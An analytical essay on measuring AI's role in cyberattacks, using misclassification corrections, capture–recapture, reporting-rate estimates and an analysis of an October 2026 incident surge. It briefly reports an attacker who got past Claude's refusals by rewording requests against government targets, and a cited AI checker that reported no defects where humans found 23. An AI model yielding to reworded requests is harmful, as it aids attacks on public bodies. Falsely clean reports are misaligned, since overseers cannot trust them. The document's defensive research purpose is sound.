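Hutchins is right that speed alone is weak evidence about AI's role in an attack. But the counterfactual baseline is what attackers would have done without AI, which may be less than what they could have done. If gangs never automated this work because it wasn't worth the trouble, and a model now makes it easy, AI has changed the result even though the techniques are old. Hutchins also wrote that he was not seeing widespread use of AI in the hands-on part of attacks. Within about two months, SOCRadar and CloudSEK had described ransomware affiliates who used AI agents for that part. Their reports weaken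 his claim but don't show how common the practice is.

Hutchins's cost estimate may not apply to easier targets. IBTimes UK's *'It's Not Script Kiddie Stuff'* (2026) reports that one hacker allegedly used AI agents to breach more than 100 company websites for about $50 each. That would be around $5,000 in total, less than he estimated for a single success. But breaking into a website is usually much less work than taking over a whole company network.

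The best test of his argument is a case in which one person did what used to take a team. Amazon's researchers described attackers who used commercial AI tools to get into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries. Ordinary scripts have been good at attacking the same kind of device hundreds of times for decades, so that number is less impressive than it sounds.

The Mexican breach is harder for Hutchins to explain. Oasis Security attributes it to a single attacker, though Live Science describes a small group. The agencies had different systems, and the campaign used more than 400 custom scripts. Dragos estimates that Claude reduced days or weeks of tool-building to hours. A script written in advance could not have adapted to each agency, or read the stolen files and suggested where to go next. One person without AI would probably have reached fewer agencies or taken much longer.

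The attacker may still have been skilled. Unit 42 saw the exposed server as a sign of inexperience, but skilled hackers can be careless too, and this one knew enough to notice when the agent was going wrong. The logs could show how much the attacker depended on Claude. Trend Micro reports that Claude often refused when a prompt identified the target as a government body, and that the attacker kept rewording the request until it complied. If the attacker made no progress while Claude was refusing, that would suggest they couldn't do the work alone. If they carried on by hand, Claude was mostly saving them time.

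Trend Micro also saw attackers with an AI agent fail against well-secured victims, and the attack on Perplexity failed too. In these cases AI seems to have helped most against weak defences, where one person could now attack more organisations. This would be mainly volume uplift, which is compatible with Hutchins's advice to get the basics of security right.

### Checking a new claim

1. Decide whether the claim is that the attacker used AI, that AI carried out certain steps, or that the attack needed AI.
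2. Find out what the investigators saw. Chats and prompts are better evidence than timing, and timing is usually better than code style.
3. Ask how often the same clue would appear in an attack without AI.
4. Trace every report back to its evidence, and count repeats once.
5. Separate what the model attempted or claimed from what the victim lost.
6. Before giving weight to a denial, ask whether the victim would have noticed a breach and admitted it.
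7. Ask what this attacker could and would have done with ordinary scripts, rented tools or more time.

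## Correcting counts for missed attacks and wrong labels

A report that wrongly credits AI with an attack inflates the count of AI-assisted attacks, and attacks that nobody reports are left out. Medical researchers face both problems when they count patients with an imperfect test, and ecologists have long estimated how many animals they failed to catch. Their formulas also work for cyberattacks, but each needs information that the incident reports don't contain.

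### Correcting for wrong labels

Suppose analysts sort attacks into those with AI and those without, and make mistakes in both directions. Their detection rate is the share of AI-enabled attacks that they label correctly. Their false-positive rate is the share of the other attacks that they wrongly label as AI-enabled. The share they report is then

reported share = detection rate × true share + false-positive rate × (1 − true share)

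Solving this for the true share gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening:

true share = (reported share − false-positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-positive rate)

The correction works well if the analyst knows the error rates. In the earlier example, software searches 100,000 news articles, of which 500 describe real AI incidents. It finds 90% of those, wrongly accepts 1% of the rest and returns 1,445 articles, or 1.445% of the total. The formula gives (1.445 − 1) ÷ (90 − 1) = 0.5%, or the correct 500 articles. But an analyst who thought the false-positive rate was 1.4% would estimate only about 50.

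In the Semperis survey, 84% of ransomware victims said that attackers had used AI. Suppose, generously, that victims recognise AI 95% of the time when attackers use it. If they also suspect it in 60% of the attacks without AI, the true share is

(84 − 60) ÷ (95 − 60) ≈ 69%

If they suspect it in 80% of those attacks, the true share is

(84 − 80) ÷ (95 − 80) ≈ 27%

Nobody has measured either rate, so the survey result is compatible with both answers.

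Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* that some combinations of error rates are impossible for a given result. The reported share is a weighted average of the detection rate and the false-positive rate, so it must lie between them. With a reported share of 84%, if victims wrongly suspect AI less than 84% of the time, they must recognise it at least 84% of the time when it is used. That is hard to believe of people who mostly saw a ransom note and some locked files. It seems likelier that many victims say yes about equally often whether or not the attackers used AI. If both rates were exactly 84%, the survey would return 84% however many attacks used AI, and the formula would divide zero by zero.

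The correction also magnifies random error. Dividing the survey's margin of error of about two points by 0.35, the difference between the two rates in the first calculation, raises it to six points, and dividing by 0.15 raises it to 14. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when this difference is small. Even these margins are too narrow, because they treat the error rates as known. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, object that researchers always have to estimate them from data.

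In a medical example, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) in an East African survey tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues estimated the test's false-positive rate from a study of 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive. Their correction lowered the estimate of HIV prevalence to 2.4%, but because the false-positive rate was based on only 32 people, the true figure could have been anywhere from zero to nearly 10%.

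The formula can't correct a reported share of zero, because the answer is always zero or less. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an AI model that checked a batch of another system's conversations and reported no defects, although human reviewers confirmed 23. Similarly, an incident response firm that has never recorded AI in its cases can't conclude that attackers don't use it without first testing whether its staff can recognise AI.

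Security companies could measure their error rates with old cases. If analysts label intrusions from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 without knowing the dates, nearly every case they attribute to a chatbot is a false positive. To estimate the detection rate, companies could give analysts only the victim's evidence from attacks for which investigators later found the attacker's chats with an AI. Neither rate would apply exactly to new attacks, and the false-positive rate is probably higher now that AI-written code is so common.

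A change in the error rates can also look like a trend. Suppose AI plays a part in 20% of attacks in two successive years, and analysts detect it in 60% of those attacks. If their false-positive rate rises from 5% to 15% because they have started to expect AI, the share they report rises from 16% to 24%. A company that publishes a yearly percentage would need to measure its error rates each year too.

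### Estimating what two lists missed

Capture–recapture began as a way to count animals. An ecologist catches 100 fish in a lake, marks them and puts them back. If 10 of the next 50 fish caught are marked, the first 100 were apparently about a fifth of all the fish, so the lake has around 500.

The same reasoning works with two lists of attacks. If list B contains a fifth of the attacks on list A, and was no more likely to catch those than any others, it contains about a fifth of all attacks. In general,

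total ≈ (attacks on list A × attacks on list B) ÷ attacks on both lists

Dutch police received 65 reports of ransomware in 2025, while a group of security companies and the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) handled 40 cases. The NCSC's *Jaarbeeld Ransomware 2025* counts 13 attacks on both lists, so there were 92 different known attacks. The formula gives an estimated total of 65 × 40 ÷ 13 = 200. For 2024, the NCSC's *Jaarbeeld Ransomware 2024* (2025) lists 101 police reports and 45 company cases, with 25 attacks on both lists, which makes 121 different attacks and an estimated total of 182. The number of known attacks therefore fell by a quarter from 2024 to 2025, while the estimated total rose by a tenth.

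The estimated rise isn't solid evidence that ransomware increased. With only 13 matches, chance could move the 2025 estimate by about 70 in either direction. The companies share their cases anonymously, so the NCSC can't fully check which cases match. Three missed matches would lower the estimate from 200 to about 160. But the overlap shows that the fall in known attacks could be just a fall in reporting.

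Meurs, Junger and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating The Number Of Ransomware Attacks*, had better data because they could match victims by name. They combined Dutch police reports from 2019 to 2022 with cases from the country's leading incident response firm and names from leak sites, where gangs publish data from victims who don't pay. The three lists contained 477 different attacks. With a third list, researchers no longer have to assume that any two lists are independent. The model can allow, for example, for a response firm that encourages its clients to go to the police. Researchers still have to assume that no further dependence involves all three lists at once.

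Meurs and colleagues estimated that 138 large companies and 219 medium-sized companies had suffered an attack. The lists contained 57 of the large companies and 88 of the medium-sized ones, about 40% of the estimated victims in each group. For companies with 50 employees or fewer, the model estimated about 2,400 missed attacks, with a range from 1,300 to 7,100. Adding one term to the model raised this estimate to about 12,000. The researchers judged the estimate for small companies unreliable because very few of these victims appeared on more than one list.

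Their results match a survey by Statistics Netherlands less closely than they concluded. The ranges that they compare with the survey's yearly rates appear to cover four years of attacks. They estimate a yearly risk of 1.3% for large companies and 0.6% for medium-sized ones, while the survey's averages are 3.2% and 1.9%. Some of the difference may come from respondents who counted failed attacks, or attacks on another company that affected their own. Any difference that this doesn't explain would mean that the lists missed even more attacks than the model estimated.

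### When lists depend on each other

If attacks on one list are more likely than other attacks to appear on the second, the overlap is too large and the estimate is too low. If they are less likely to appear there, the estimate is too high. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* describes both errors in Norwegian records of deaths at work and quotes a warning that nobody can test for them directly.

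Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014), in *Recapture or Precapture?*, studied what happens when organisations pass cases to each other. They combined records of drug treatment, arrests and probation in England, which listed 192,551 people with serious drug problems. The courts and police send many of these people to treatment, so the lists are not independent. Four statistical models fitted the data perfectly but put the true number at 288,000, 373,000, 404,000 and 927,000. Experts had to use other evidence to reject the highest figure as infeasible.

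Lists of AI-enabled attacks would have similar problems. Anthropic shares intelligence with other companies, so an attack in its records is more likely to turn up in a security vendor's, which would make an estimate too low. But an attacker who runs an open-weight model on his own computer never appears in a developer's records, although a vendor may find traces on the victim's network. Attacks that only one kind of company can see reduce the overlap between the lists, which would make the estimate too high. These errors could partly cancel, but nobody could tell from the lists by how much.

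False cases on one list inflate a two-list estimate because they seldom match anything on the other list. According to *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, they multiply the estimate by one divided by the share of entries that are real. If only 80% of a vendor's AI cases involved AI, the estimate would be 25% too high. Researchers should therefore check the labels before estimating how many cases the lists missed, as *Improving estimates of pertussis burden in Ontario, Canada 2010–2017* did for whooping cough.

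A narrow margin of error doesn't show that the assumptions hold. In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) tested capture–recapture on AI agent logs, using a separate record that gave the true number of actions. In one test, two of the three logs lost 20% more of the actions that the third couldn't record. The 95% interval, which should contain the true number 95 times in 100, then contained it only 19 times in 100. It was barely wider than before, so an analyst without the true number would have had no warning.

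### Chao's lower bound

Many databases draw on dozens of sources instead of two or three complete lists. The statistician Anne Chao found a way to estimate the number of missed cases from only the number found once and the number found twice.

Suppose there are N attacks, and independent publishers report each one λ times on average, with the reports spread at random. The Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of random events, then gives

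never reported = N × e^(−λ)

reported once = N × λ × e^(−λ)

reported twice = N × (λ² ÷ 2) × e^(−λ)

Squaring the number reported once and dividing it by twice the number reported twice leaves N × e^(−λ), which is the number never reported. So

total ≈ observed + (found once)² ÷ (2 × found twice)

Attacks that ten publishers covered hardly help estimate how many attacks were missed, because nobody was likely to miss attacks that prominent. *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors* similarly states that rare species contain almost all the information about the species nobody found.

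Some attacks are much easier to notice than others. Hard-to-notice attacks add more to the number missed than the formula allows for, so the true total should be at least as high as the formula's estimate. *A comprehensive review and evaluation of species richness estimation* notes that Chao proved this for large samples.

*AI Hacking Incidents*, the database of published cases, has 258 entries with a known publisher. Of these, 201 have one independent publisher and 57 have two or more. The site doesn't give a separate number for exactly two, so the calculation has to treat all 57 as found twice:

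258 + 201² ÷ (2 × 57) ≈ 612

If some of the 57 had three or more publishers, the result would be higher. By this estimate, the database has found at most about 42% of the attacks it is looking for. However, small changes to the data have large effects:

| If … | Found once | Found twice | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| the data are right as they stand | 201 | 57 | 612 |
| 20 single-source entries are false | 181 | 57 | 525 |
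| 20 single-source entries are really 10 attacks that two companies named differently | 181 | 67 | 492 |
| 28 of the 57 rest on one investigation that others repeated | 229 | 29 | 1,162 |

Removing 20 false entries lowers the estimate by 87, so each had added more than four to it on average. The database labels 33 entries "suspected", so assuming 20 false ones is not extreme. Biologists have the same problem with sequencing errors, which create false species that each appear only once. With enough such errors, the formula no longer gives a lower bound.

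Copying, by contrast, makes the formula underestimate how many attacks were missed, because an attack that one publisher found and another only repeated is counted as found twice. The site tries to count only independent publishers, but independence can be hard to judge, as with the companies that backed Gambit's account of the Mexican breach.

The formula also assumes that many publishers could have found each attack. But some evidence is visible to only one company, such as a conversation with Claude before an attack begins. *Some general points regarding Ledberg and Wennberg* gives a version for a fixed number of sources, M, which multiplies the estimate of missed cases by (M − 1) ÷ M. If only three sources could see a typical attack, the total would fall from 612 to 494. Attacks that only one source can see need a separate model, because a second source can never report them. Statisticians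 call an unexpectedly large number of cases found only once "one-inflation", and *Bayesian analysis of one‐inflated models for elusive population size estimation* traces the idea to work on criminal populations.

Finally, some attacks can never be reported, because the victim didn't notice them and the attacker's model kept no records that an outsider could read. No calculation based on published cases can count those attacks. Anthropic alone banned at least 832 accounts for malicious cyber activity in a year. Accounts are not attacks, but with that many bans by one company, 612 is unlikely to be close to the total number of attacks in almost four years.

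### More attacks or more reporting

The database has 80 attacks for 2025 and 177 for 2026 up to 17 November. At the same pace, 2026 would end with about 201, 2.5 times the 2025 count. If we ignore false reports, the 80 could mean that there were 800 attacks and 10% became public. The 201 could then mean 2,010 attacks at the same reporting rate, or the same 800 attacks at a reporting rate of about 25%.

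More data of the same kind would not separate the number of attacks from the reporting rate. *Analysis and Methods to Mitigate Effects of Under-reporting in Count Data* (2021) notes that the data are always consistent with people having reported every case, so extra assumptions are needed. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which collects failures of AI agents, warns that its counts reflect who publishes, and doesn't use them to estimate how often failures happen.

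The reporting rate can easily change. *On the evolution of data breach reporting patterns and frequency* (Avanzi, Tan and colleagues, 2023) lists three reasons why counts of data breaches can grow while the risk stays the same: new laws require companies to report, the media pay more attention, and database editors add more sources. More media attention and more sources could both have affected the AI database.

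*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) argues that trends are more reliable than totals if the biases stay the same. For example, a database that always misses 90% of attacks still gives the correct growth rate. But it is hard to know whether the share of missed attacks has stayed the same, particularly for a subject this new.

Comparing two kinds of entry from the same database can help separate a real increase in attacks from a general rise in reporting. From 2025 to 2026, the annualized number of attacks in which AI did some of the attack work grew about sevenfold, while the number in which AI only assisted a person grew by about two-thirds. A general rise in reporting would have raised both by the same proportion, so it can't fully explain the sevenfold growth, but a change in what people find worth reporting still could.

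### Adding what is known about reporting

In a Bayesian model, the analyst states the extra assumption explicitly as a prior, which assigns a probability to each plausible reporting rate. The model then combines the prior with the counts. Stoner, Economou and Drummond (2018) used this method for tuberculosis in Brazil in *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data*. They let the true number of cases depend on conditions such as unemployment and crowded housing, and the reporting rate depend on how quickly patients received treatment.

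The data couldn't show whether a factor affected the disease or only its reporting, so the researchers had to decide that themselves. This would be difficult for AI-enabled attacks. News coverage of AI, for example, might give criminals ideas and also make companies more likely to publish incident reports. The researchers also had outside studies that put Brazil's detection rate between 84% and 91%, but nobody has a comparable figure for AI-enabled attacks.

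The estimated growth in attacks depends heavily on the analyst's prior for how the reporting rate changed. Suppose an analyst's best guess is that the reporting rate for AI-enabled attacks rose by half between 2025 and 2026, and the analyst is 95% sure that it changed by a factor between 0.75 and 3. Combining this prior with the database's counts gives a best estimate that attacks grew 1.7-fold, with a range from 0.8 to 3.5, and a probability of about 91% that they grew at all. A second analyst, who is just as uncertain but thinks the reporting rate rose 2.2-fold, gets a probability of only 64% from the same counts. Stating the prior is more useful than giving a growth figure with a hidden assumption that reporting stayed the same, because readers who disagree with the prior can see how the answer changes.

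### From inside the Hive gang

The best way to measure a reporting rate is to observe attacks without relying on victims' reports. In July 2022, FBI agents secretly gained access to the control panel of Hive, a ransomware group. For about seven months, they could identify victims directly and offer them decryption keys. The U.S. Department of Justice counted more than 1,500 Hive victims in over 80 countries. FBI Director Christopher Wray then announced that only about 20% of Hive's victims had reported potential issues to law enforcement (Rev, *Attorney General Merrick Garland Makes Ransomware Announcement Transcript*, 2023).

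So for every Hive victim who went to the police, about four others did not. An analyst with 100 police reports from Hive's victims would estimate 500 attacks, without having to assume that any lists were independent. But the one-in-five rate is a round number for one gang, and it covers only reports to police. The share of attacks that reached a public database was probably lower still, and far fewer accounts could have contained any information about the attackers' tools.

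Reporting rates also vary widely between victims. Meurs and colleagues cite earlier work finding that only 2.8% to 5.1% of victims reported attacks by DeadBolt, ransomware that mainly hit individuals and small businesses. DeadBolt is another rare case with good outside evidence. The gang released its decryption keys through bitcoin transactions, and *Cybercrime Bitcoin Revenue Estimations* (2023) describes techniques that may have found nearly all the payments to the gang.

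These differences matter if AI changes whom attackers choose. Suppose 500 attacks hit larger companies, which report 40% of them, and 500 hit small companies, which report 4%. That produces 220 reports. If AI then makes it worthwhile to attack another 1,000 small companies, the number of attacks doubles, but the number of reports rises only 18%, to 260. A count of reports could therefore miss most of the increase in attacks on small companies that AI causes.

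Researchers could measure the reporting rate for AI-enabled attacks in a similar way. Someone with access to the AI chats that SOCRadar found on ransomware affiliates' open servers could list the confirmed break-ins, then check how many had been publicly reported and how many of those reports mentioned AI. The result would apply only to attackers careless enough to leave such records exposed, but it would be a much better basis for a prior than a guess.

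### Attacks that are not public yet

Insurers call cases that have happened but are not yet known "incurred but not reported", and estimate them from past delays:

eventual total ≈ reports so far ÷ share that normally appears by this point

If 40% of attacks normally become public within two months, and 12 attacks from two months ago are public now, the eventual total should be about 30. To find the normal delay, analysts make a table with a row for each month in which attacks happened and a column for each number of months before they were reported. *Bayesian Nowcasting Data Breach IBNR Incidents* (2024) uses such a table for American data breaches, but excludes breaches that took more than a year to become public.

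The delay can also change. If only 30% of attacks now appear within two months, the 12 reports imply 40 attacks, not 30. Avanzi and colleagues studied breaches that companies had to report to the authorities in eight American states, and found that delays were getting longer. After correcting for delays, they found that the number of breaches was fairly stable before 2020 and then rose. An analyst who ignored the longer delays would have missed part of that rise.

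Because of state laws, Avanzi and colleagues had fairly consistent data on when each breach happened and when it was reported. The AI database has no such history yet, because its editor collected most cases at once. Correcting for delay would raise the 2.5-fold growth figure, but it would not account for attacks that never become public.

### Bounds instead of a single number

An analyst who can't justify a single value for an unknown rate can calculate the result for its lowest and highest plausible values. For the 84% in Semperis' survey, suppose victims recognise AI at least 95% of the time but their false-positive rate could be anything. The true share could be anywhere from 0% to 88%. Narrowing that range much would require some limit on how often victims wrongly suspect AI.

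Bounds are more useful when investigators have examined some of the attacks properly. Suppose a response firm has good enough logs for 60% of its cases and finds AI in 30% of those, which is 18% of all its cases. The true share is 18% if none of the cases with poor logs involved AI, and 58% if all of them did. This range is wide, but it doesn't depend on any assumption about the cases with poor logs. Better logs would narrow it more than additional cases would.

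The same method can replace the assumption that two lists are independent. In the Dutch data for 2025, 52 attacks were only on the police list, 27 were only on the companies' list and 13 were on both. If the lists are independent, an estimated 52 × 27 ÷ 13 = 108 attacks are on neither list. To allow for dependence, an analyst multiplies the 108 by an odds ratio, which is 1 if the lists are independent and higher if attacks on one list are more likely to be on the other. For odds ratios from 0.5 to 3, the estimated total, including the 92 listed attacks, ranges from 146 to 416. Values above 1 seem more plausible here, because a serious attack gives the victim reason both to hire help and to call the police.

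If the reporting rate did not fall, and rose by a factor of k at most, attacks in the AI database's category grew by a factor of between 2.5 ÷ k and 2.5. Anyone who thinks they did not grow has to argue that reporting became at least 2.5 times as likely within a year. That is possible for a subject that attracted so much attention, but evidence such as SOCRadar's servers could test it.

Sometimes the range is too wide to be useful. Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate if the plausible values differ by more than a factor of 100. Those for the total number of AI-enabled attacks since 2023 differ by more than that. The database's 146 confirmed cases are a reasonable minimum, but the maximum is every cyberattack in the world, and Britain alone may have had 9,000 ransomware crimes in a single year. For a narrower question, such as how many of one response firm's ransomware cases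 involved AI, the total number of cases is known and someone can check the records.

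## Separating the effect of AI from other causes of a rise in attacks

Even a correct count of attacks doesn't show why the number went up. In October 2026 many security companies had far more work than usual, and most news coverage attributed this to AI. The month is a useful test case because more than a dozen companies described what they saw, and a few of them saw no rise.

### Black October

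People on online forums were calling October "Black October" before it ended. The Daily Dot's *Is AI Making Cyberattacks Harder To Stop?* (2026) describes a Reddit thread in which one user called the previous 48 hours the most serious in the history of cybersecurity. The thread covered several break-ins and newly disclosed vulnerabilities in widely used software, including PHP, a programming language used by many websites. European governments took websites offline on 21 October after researchers used AI to find old flaws in PHP. On 29 October, hackers stole $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance.

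The best figures come from the Reuters story with the gang's "too busy" message, for which Raphael Satter surveyed 16 incident response, technology and insurance firms. The figures below are from the Claims Journal reprint, except Wiz's, which is from a company blog post.

| Firm | October figure | What it measures | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sygnia | 3 times as many | Cyberattacks | October 2025 |
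| Kroll | Up 72% | Responders' caseload | Same period of 2025 |
| LevelBlue | Up 60% | Responders' caseload | Same period of 2025 |
| Rapid7 | Up 41%, severe incidents level | Incidents | October 2025 |
| Booz Allen Hamilton | Up 27% | Responders' caseload | Same period of 2025 |
| Sophos | Flat, billable hours up 23% | Incidents | A year earlier |
| Huntress | Flat | Incidents | A year earlier |
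| Arctic Wolf, eSentire, Veeam | Up by about two-thirds | Incidents or critical cases | October 2025 or a "comparable" period |
| Cisco | More than double | Incidents | Its 2026 average |
| GuidePoint Security | 5 times as many | Regular customers' calls for response teams | Not stated |
| Wiz | 3 times as many | Requests to investigate suspected breaches | Not stated |
| SentinelOne | A record | Incidents and requests | Its whole history |
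| Palo Alto Networks | A surge, no number | Attacks | Not stated |
| Microsoft | Increases "across the board", no number | Incidents | Not stated |
| NTT | "Skyrocketing", no number | Attacks in Japan | Not stated |

Satter wrote that many firms put the increase between 30% and 100%. *Security companies are turning away would-be clients* (Kobie, 2026) also gives that range, but it opens with security firms' claim that "data breaches have doubled since last year". Of the seven firms with a clear year-on-year figure, only Sygnia reported an increase of 100% or more.

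None of the figures separates attacks that used AI from attacks that didn't. The survey measures how busy the firms were, and the explanation comes from the people Satter interviewed.

### Pooling seven of the figures

Seven firms reported roughly the same measure, the number of incidents in October 2026 divided by the number a year earlier. The ratios are 3.0 for Sygnia, 1.72 for Kroll, 1.60 for LevelBlue, 1.41 for Rapid7, 1.27 for Booz Allen Hamilton, and 1.0 for both Sophos and Huntress. The median is 1.41.

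To average ratios, statisticians usually multiply them together and take a root, which gives the geometric mean. If one firm's incidents double and another's halve, the geometric mean is 1, as it should be, while the ordinary average is 1.25. For the seven firms,

(3.0 × 1.72 × 1.60 × 1.41 × 1.27 × 1.0 × 1.0)^(1/7) ≈ 1.47

The margin of error comes from the natural logarithms of the ratios, which average 0.385 and have a standard deviation of 0.379. Dividing the standard deviation by the square root of seven gives a standard error of 0.143. With only seven firms, the 95% margin is about 2.45 times the standard error, or 0.35. Converting back from logarithms gives a range of 1.04 to 2.09.

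The average depends heavily on Sygnia. Without it, the geometric mean falls to 1.30. Including Arctic Wolf, eSentire and Veeam at 1.67 each would raise it to 1.53, but some of them may have used a different comparison period. The typical firm therefore seems to have had perhaps 30 to 50% more incidents than a year before.

The range of 1.04 to 2.09 reflects only the differences between these seven firms. It assumes they are a random sample of all security companies, which they are not. A company overwhelmed with work has a dramatic story and a reason to publicise it, so it may be more likely to reply to a journalist than one that had a quiet October. Satter included firms with flat counts, so he was not looking only for increases, but nobody outside Reuters knows how many firms he approached.

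The calculation also gives every firm the same weight. Suppose one firm went from 10 cases to 30 and another stayed at 60. The geometric mean of the two ratios is 1.73, but the total rose from 70 to 90, a ratio of only 1.29. To weight the firms properly, an analyst would need their case numbers, which Reuters did not publish. With those numbers, the analyst could also estimate how much of each firm's change might be due to chance. For example, random variation could easily produce a 40% rise from 20 cases to 28.

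A security company that gains customers every year will report more incidents every year, even if each customer's risk stays the same. If Rapid7 had 30% more customers in October 2026 than a year earlier, a 41% rise in incidents would be a rise of only about 8% per customer (1.41 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 1.08).

Finally, the firms share clients. A victim may have one company monitoring its computers and hire another to investigate, and both would count the attack. *The humans burning out on AI's cyber frontlines* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Palo Alto Networks also passes work to subcontractors. Double counting doesn't change the growth rate if the share of attacks counted twice stays constant, but that share probably increases in a month when firms are short of staff and hand work to each other.

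### Was October a sudden jump?

Rapid7's Christiaan Beek attributed the company's 41% rise to "a year-long climb in volume". Steady growth of 2.9% a month would produce that rise in a year (1.029^12 ≈ 1.41). However, a comparison with the previous October can't distinguish steady growth from a sudden jump at the end of the year.

Cisco's figure can't go into the pool because it uses a different comparison, but it is better evidence of a jump. Steady growth would have to be about 17% a month, or more than sixfold a year, for October to be double the average of the previous nine months. Something probably changed at Cisco in October or shortly before.

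Claims Journal's *AI Advances Coincide With Sharp Rise in Cyber Incidents, Marsh Data Shows* (2026) reports that clients of the insurance broker Marsh had 105 incidents in the last two weeks of October 2026, compared with 48 in the last two weeks of May. The ratio is 2.2, with a margin of error from about 1.6 to 3.1 if the incidents were independent of each other.

But many incidents are not independent. According to *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026), the hacker who used AI agents to break into about 100 companies for roughly $50 each did so within a few weeks of 25 September, after trying more than 1,200 websites. If several victims of one campaign are clients of the same broker, a single hacker can noticeably raise that broker's count. If every campaign hit five Marsh clients, for example, the 105 incidents would come from 21 campaigns,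 and the margin would widen to between 1.0 and 4.7.

Marsh's comparison also covers only two fortnights, and the second includes the disclosure of the PHP flaws. Weekly counts for the whole year would show whether October was unusually high or May unusually low. Growth in the number of insured companies probably explains little of the rise. The research company GlobalData expects cyber insurance premiums worldwide to grow 6.9% in 2026, far too little to account for a doubling within five months unless Marsh grew much faster than the market.

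Meredith Schnur, who leads Marsh's cyber practice in the US and Canada, said "we could attribute AI to a significant number of these", based on signs that attackers use AI to find vulnerabilities. The article's headline says that AI advances "coincide" with the rise, which is all the counts can show, but its first sentence says that AI is accelerating attacks and causing more incidents.

### Other causes of a busy October

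The PHP flaws are the most obvious rival explanation, but they are hard to classify because researchers found them with AI. If attackers then exploited the flaws without AI, AI would still have helped cause those attacks, but this would not count as misuse uplift, which includes only what attackers gained from their own use of AI. Respondents to a survey that asked only whether "AI" was behind the extra work could therefore correctly answer yes even if no attacker had used a model.

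Defenders' use of AI had been creating work for months. After Claude Mythos Preview was announced in April, Anthropic and OpenAI began using their most advanced models to find flaws in important software. Epoch AI (2026) counted about 1,550 high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities published by notable organisations in June, more than three times the monthly record before that announcement. Companies have to check whether each one affects them. But as The Daily Dot points out, a rise in disclosed vulnerabilities doesn't mean successful attacks rose at the same rate.

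Many of October's calls may have been precautionary. Samantha Lewis, head of threat intelligence at the security company Armadin, told Sabin that customers had inundated her team with questions about whether the newly found flaws exposed them. The team spent days sorting through hundreds of supposed exploits, many of which didn't work. Precautionary calls could help explain the large increases at GuidePoint and Wiz, which counted calls and requests, not confirmed attacks. They are a weaker explanation for the increases at firms that counted incidents, unless those firms open an incident for every suspicion.

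October also follows a seasonal low. Justin Timothy, a consultant at GuidePoint, told Sabin that ransomware gangs returning from a summer lull had already swamped him before Black October. Comparing October with the previous October removes a pattern that repeats every year, so the summer lull is a problem mainly for figures like Cisco's, whose 2026 average includes the summer.

Some of October's news was about older attacks. The Daily Dot's examples include a compromise of the backup program AOMEI Backupper, in which attackers had tampered with the company's update servers between April and July. If victims discovered such an attack and called a response firm in October, it would count as an October incident.

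A shortage of investigators can also make demand look higher than it is. Sygnia turned away as many victims on 29 October as it had from January to June. A victim whom one firm rejects will call another. If every firm rejects a share q of callers, and victims keep calling until someone accepts them, then

calls per victim = 1 ÷ (1 − q)

When firms reject half of all callers, each victim makes two calls on average, so the total number of calls doubles even though the number of victims stays the same.

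Firms can also run out of investigators without a rise in attacks, if each case takes more time or more people. A firm that gets ten cases a week has 20 open at once if each takes two weeks, and 30 if each takes three. Schnur said that organisations were taking longer to contain attacks. Troy Bettencourt, who runs incident response at Palo Alto Networks, told Sabin that investigations one consultant used to handle now need teams of five to 20 people. Sophos' figures fit this explanation, since its billable hours rose by 23% while its number of incidents stayed flat.

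The shortage has the opposite effect on counts of incidents that firms handled. A firm whose staff can investigate 50 cases a month will report at most 50, even if 200 victims call. Counts of calls are therefore probably too high and some counts of handled cases too low, so an analyst should never average the two.

AI misuse remains a plausible cause of part of the rise. The $50 breaches show that one person with agents can create around a hundred victims in a few weeks. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Forlini that models had become better at hacking and more able to act on their own over the previous year. But Rapid7's increase was in less serious intrusions, and the number of severe incidents stayed level. Volume uplift from cheap automated attacks would produce this pattern, but so would worried customers starting to report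 minor problems they used to ignore.

### Comparing attacks AI helps with and attacks it doesn't

A control group can separate these explanations. An insurer or broker such as Marsh also hears about lost laptops and emails sent to the wrong person. Attackers' use of AI can't cause those, but a general increase in clients' willingness to report would affect them too. Comparing the growth of the two kinds of incident is called difference-in-differences. For counts, it works by dividing one growth ratio by the other:

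estimated effect = (hacks after ÷ hacks before) ÷ (accidents after ÷ accidents before)

Suppose clients reported 200 hacks in one October and 300 in the next, while reported accidents rose from 50 to 60. Hacks grew by a factor of 1.5 and accidents by 1.2, so the estimated effect is 1.5 ÷ 1.2 = 1.25. More reporting accounts for a 20% rise in reported hacks, and something specific to hacking accounts for a further 25% on top of that.

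This calculation assumes that hacks and accidents would have grown at the same rate without the change in attackers' use of AI. Analysts can partly test this by checking whether the two grew at similar rates in earlier years. They also have to assume that news coverage affected clients' reporting of both equally. That is doubtful here, because stories about Black October gave clients a reason to report hacks but not lost laptops.

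The estimate is also much less certain than the original rise. With the numbers above, the 95% range runs from about 0.8 to 1.9, mostly because there are so few accidents. A broker might therefore need to combine several months of data or pool data with other brokers.

Comparing hacks with accidents can't control for the PHP flaws, since the flaws affect only hacks. Researchers could instead compare clients whose websites run on PHP with those whose websites don't, before and after 21 October. The flaws would be the likelier cause if incidents rose only among the PHP users, and a poor explanation if incidents rose equally in both groups. This comparison would work only if the two groups were otherwise similar, and if attackers did not neglect the clients without PHP to concentrate on easier targets.

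Comparing attacks that AI helps with more to attacks it helps with less would be better still. Break-ins by employees who misuse their own passwords are one possible control. But attacks that AI doesn't help with at all are hard to find, since even a dishonest employee can ask a chatbot which files are worth stealing. If AI increases the control attacks too, the comparison will underestimate its effect. Rapid7's severe incidents would be a bad control because using them would assume that AI can't help with severe attacks, which is one of the things researchers want to find out.

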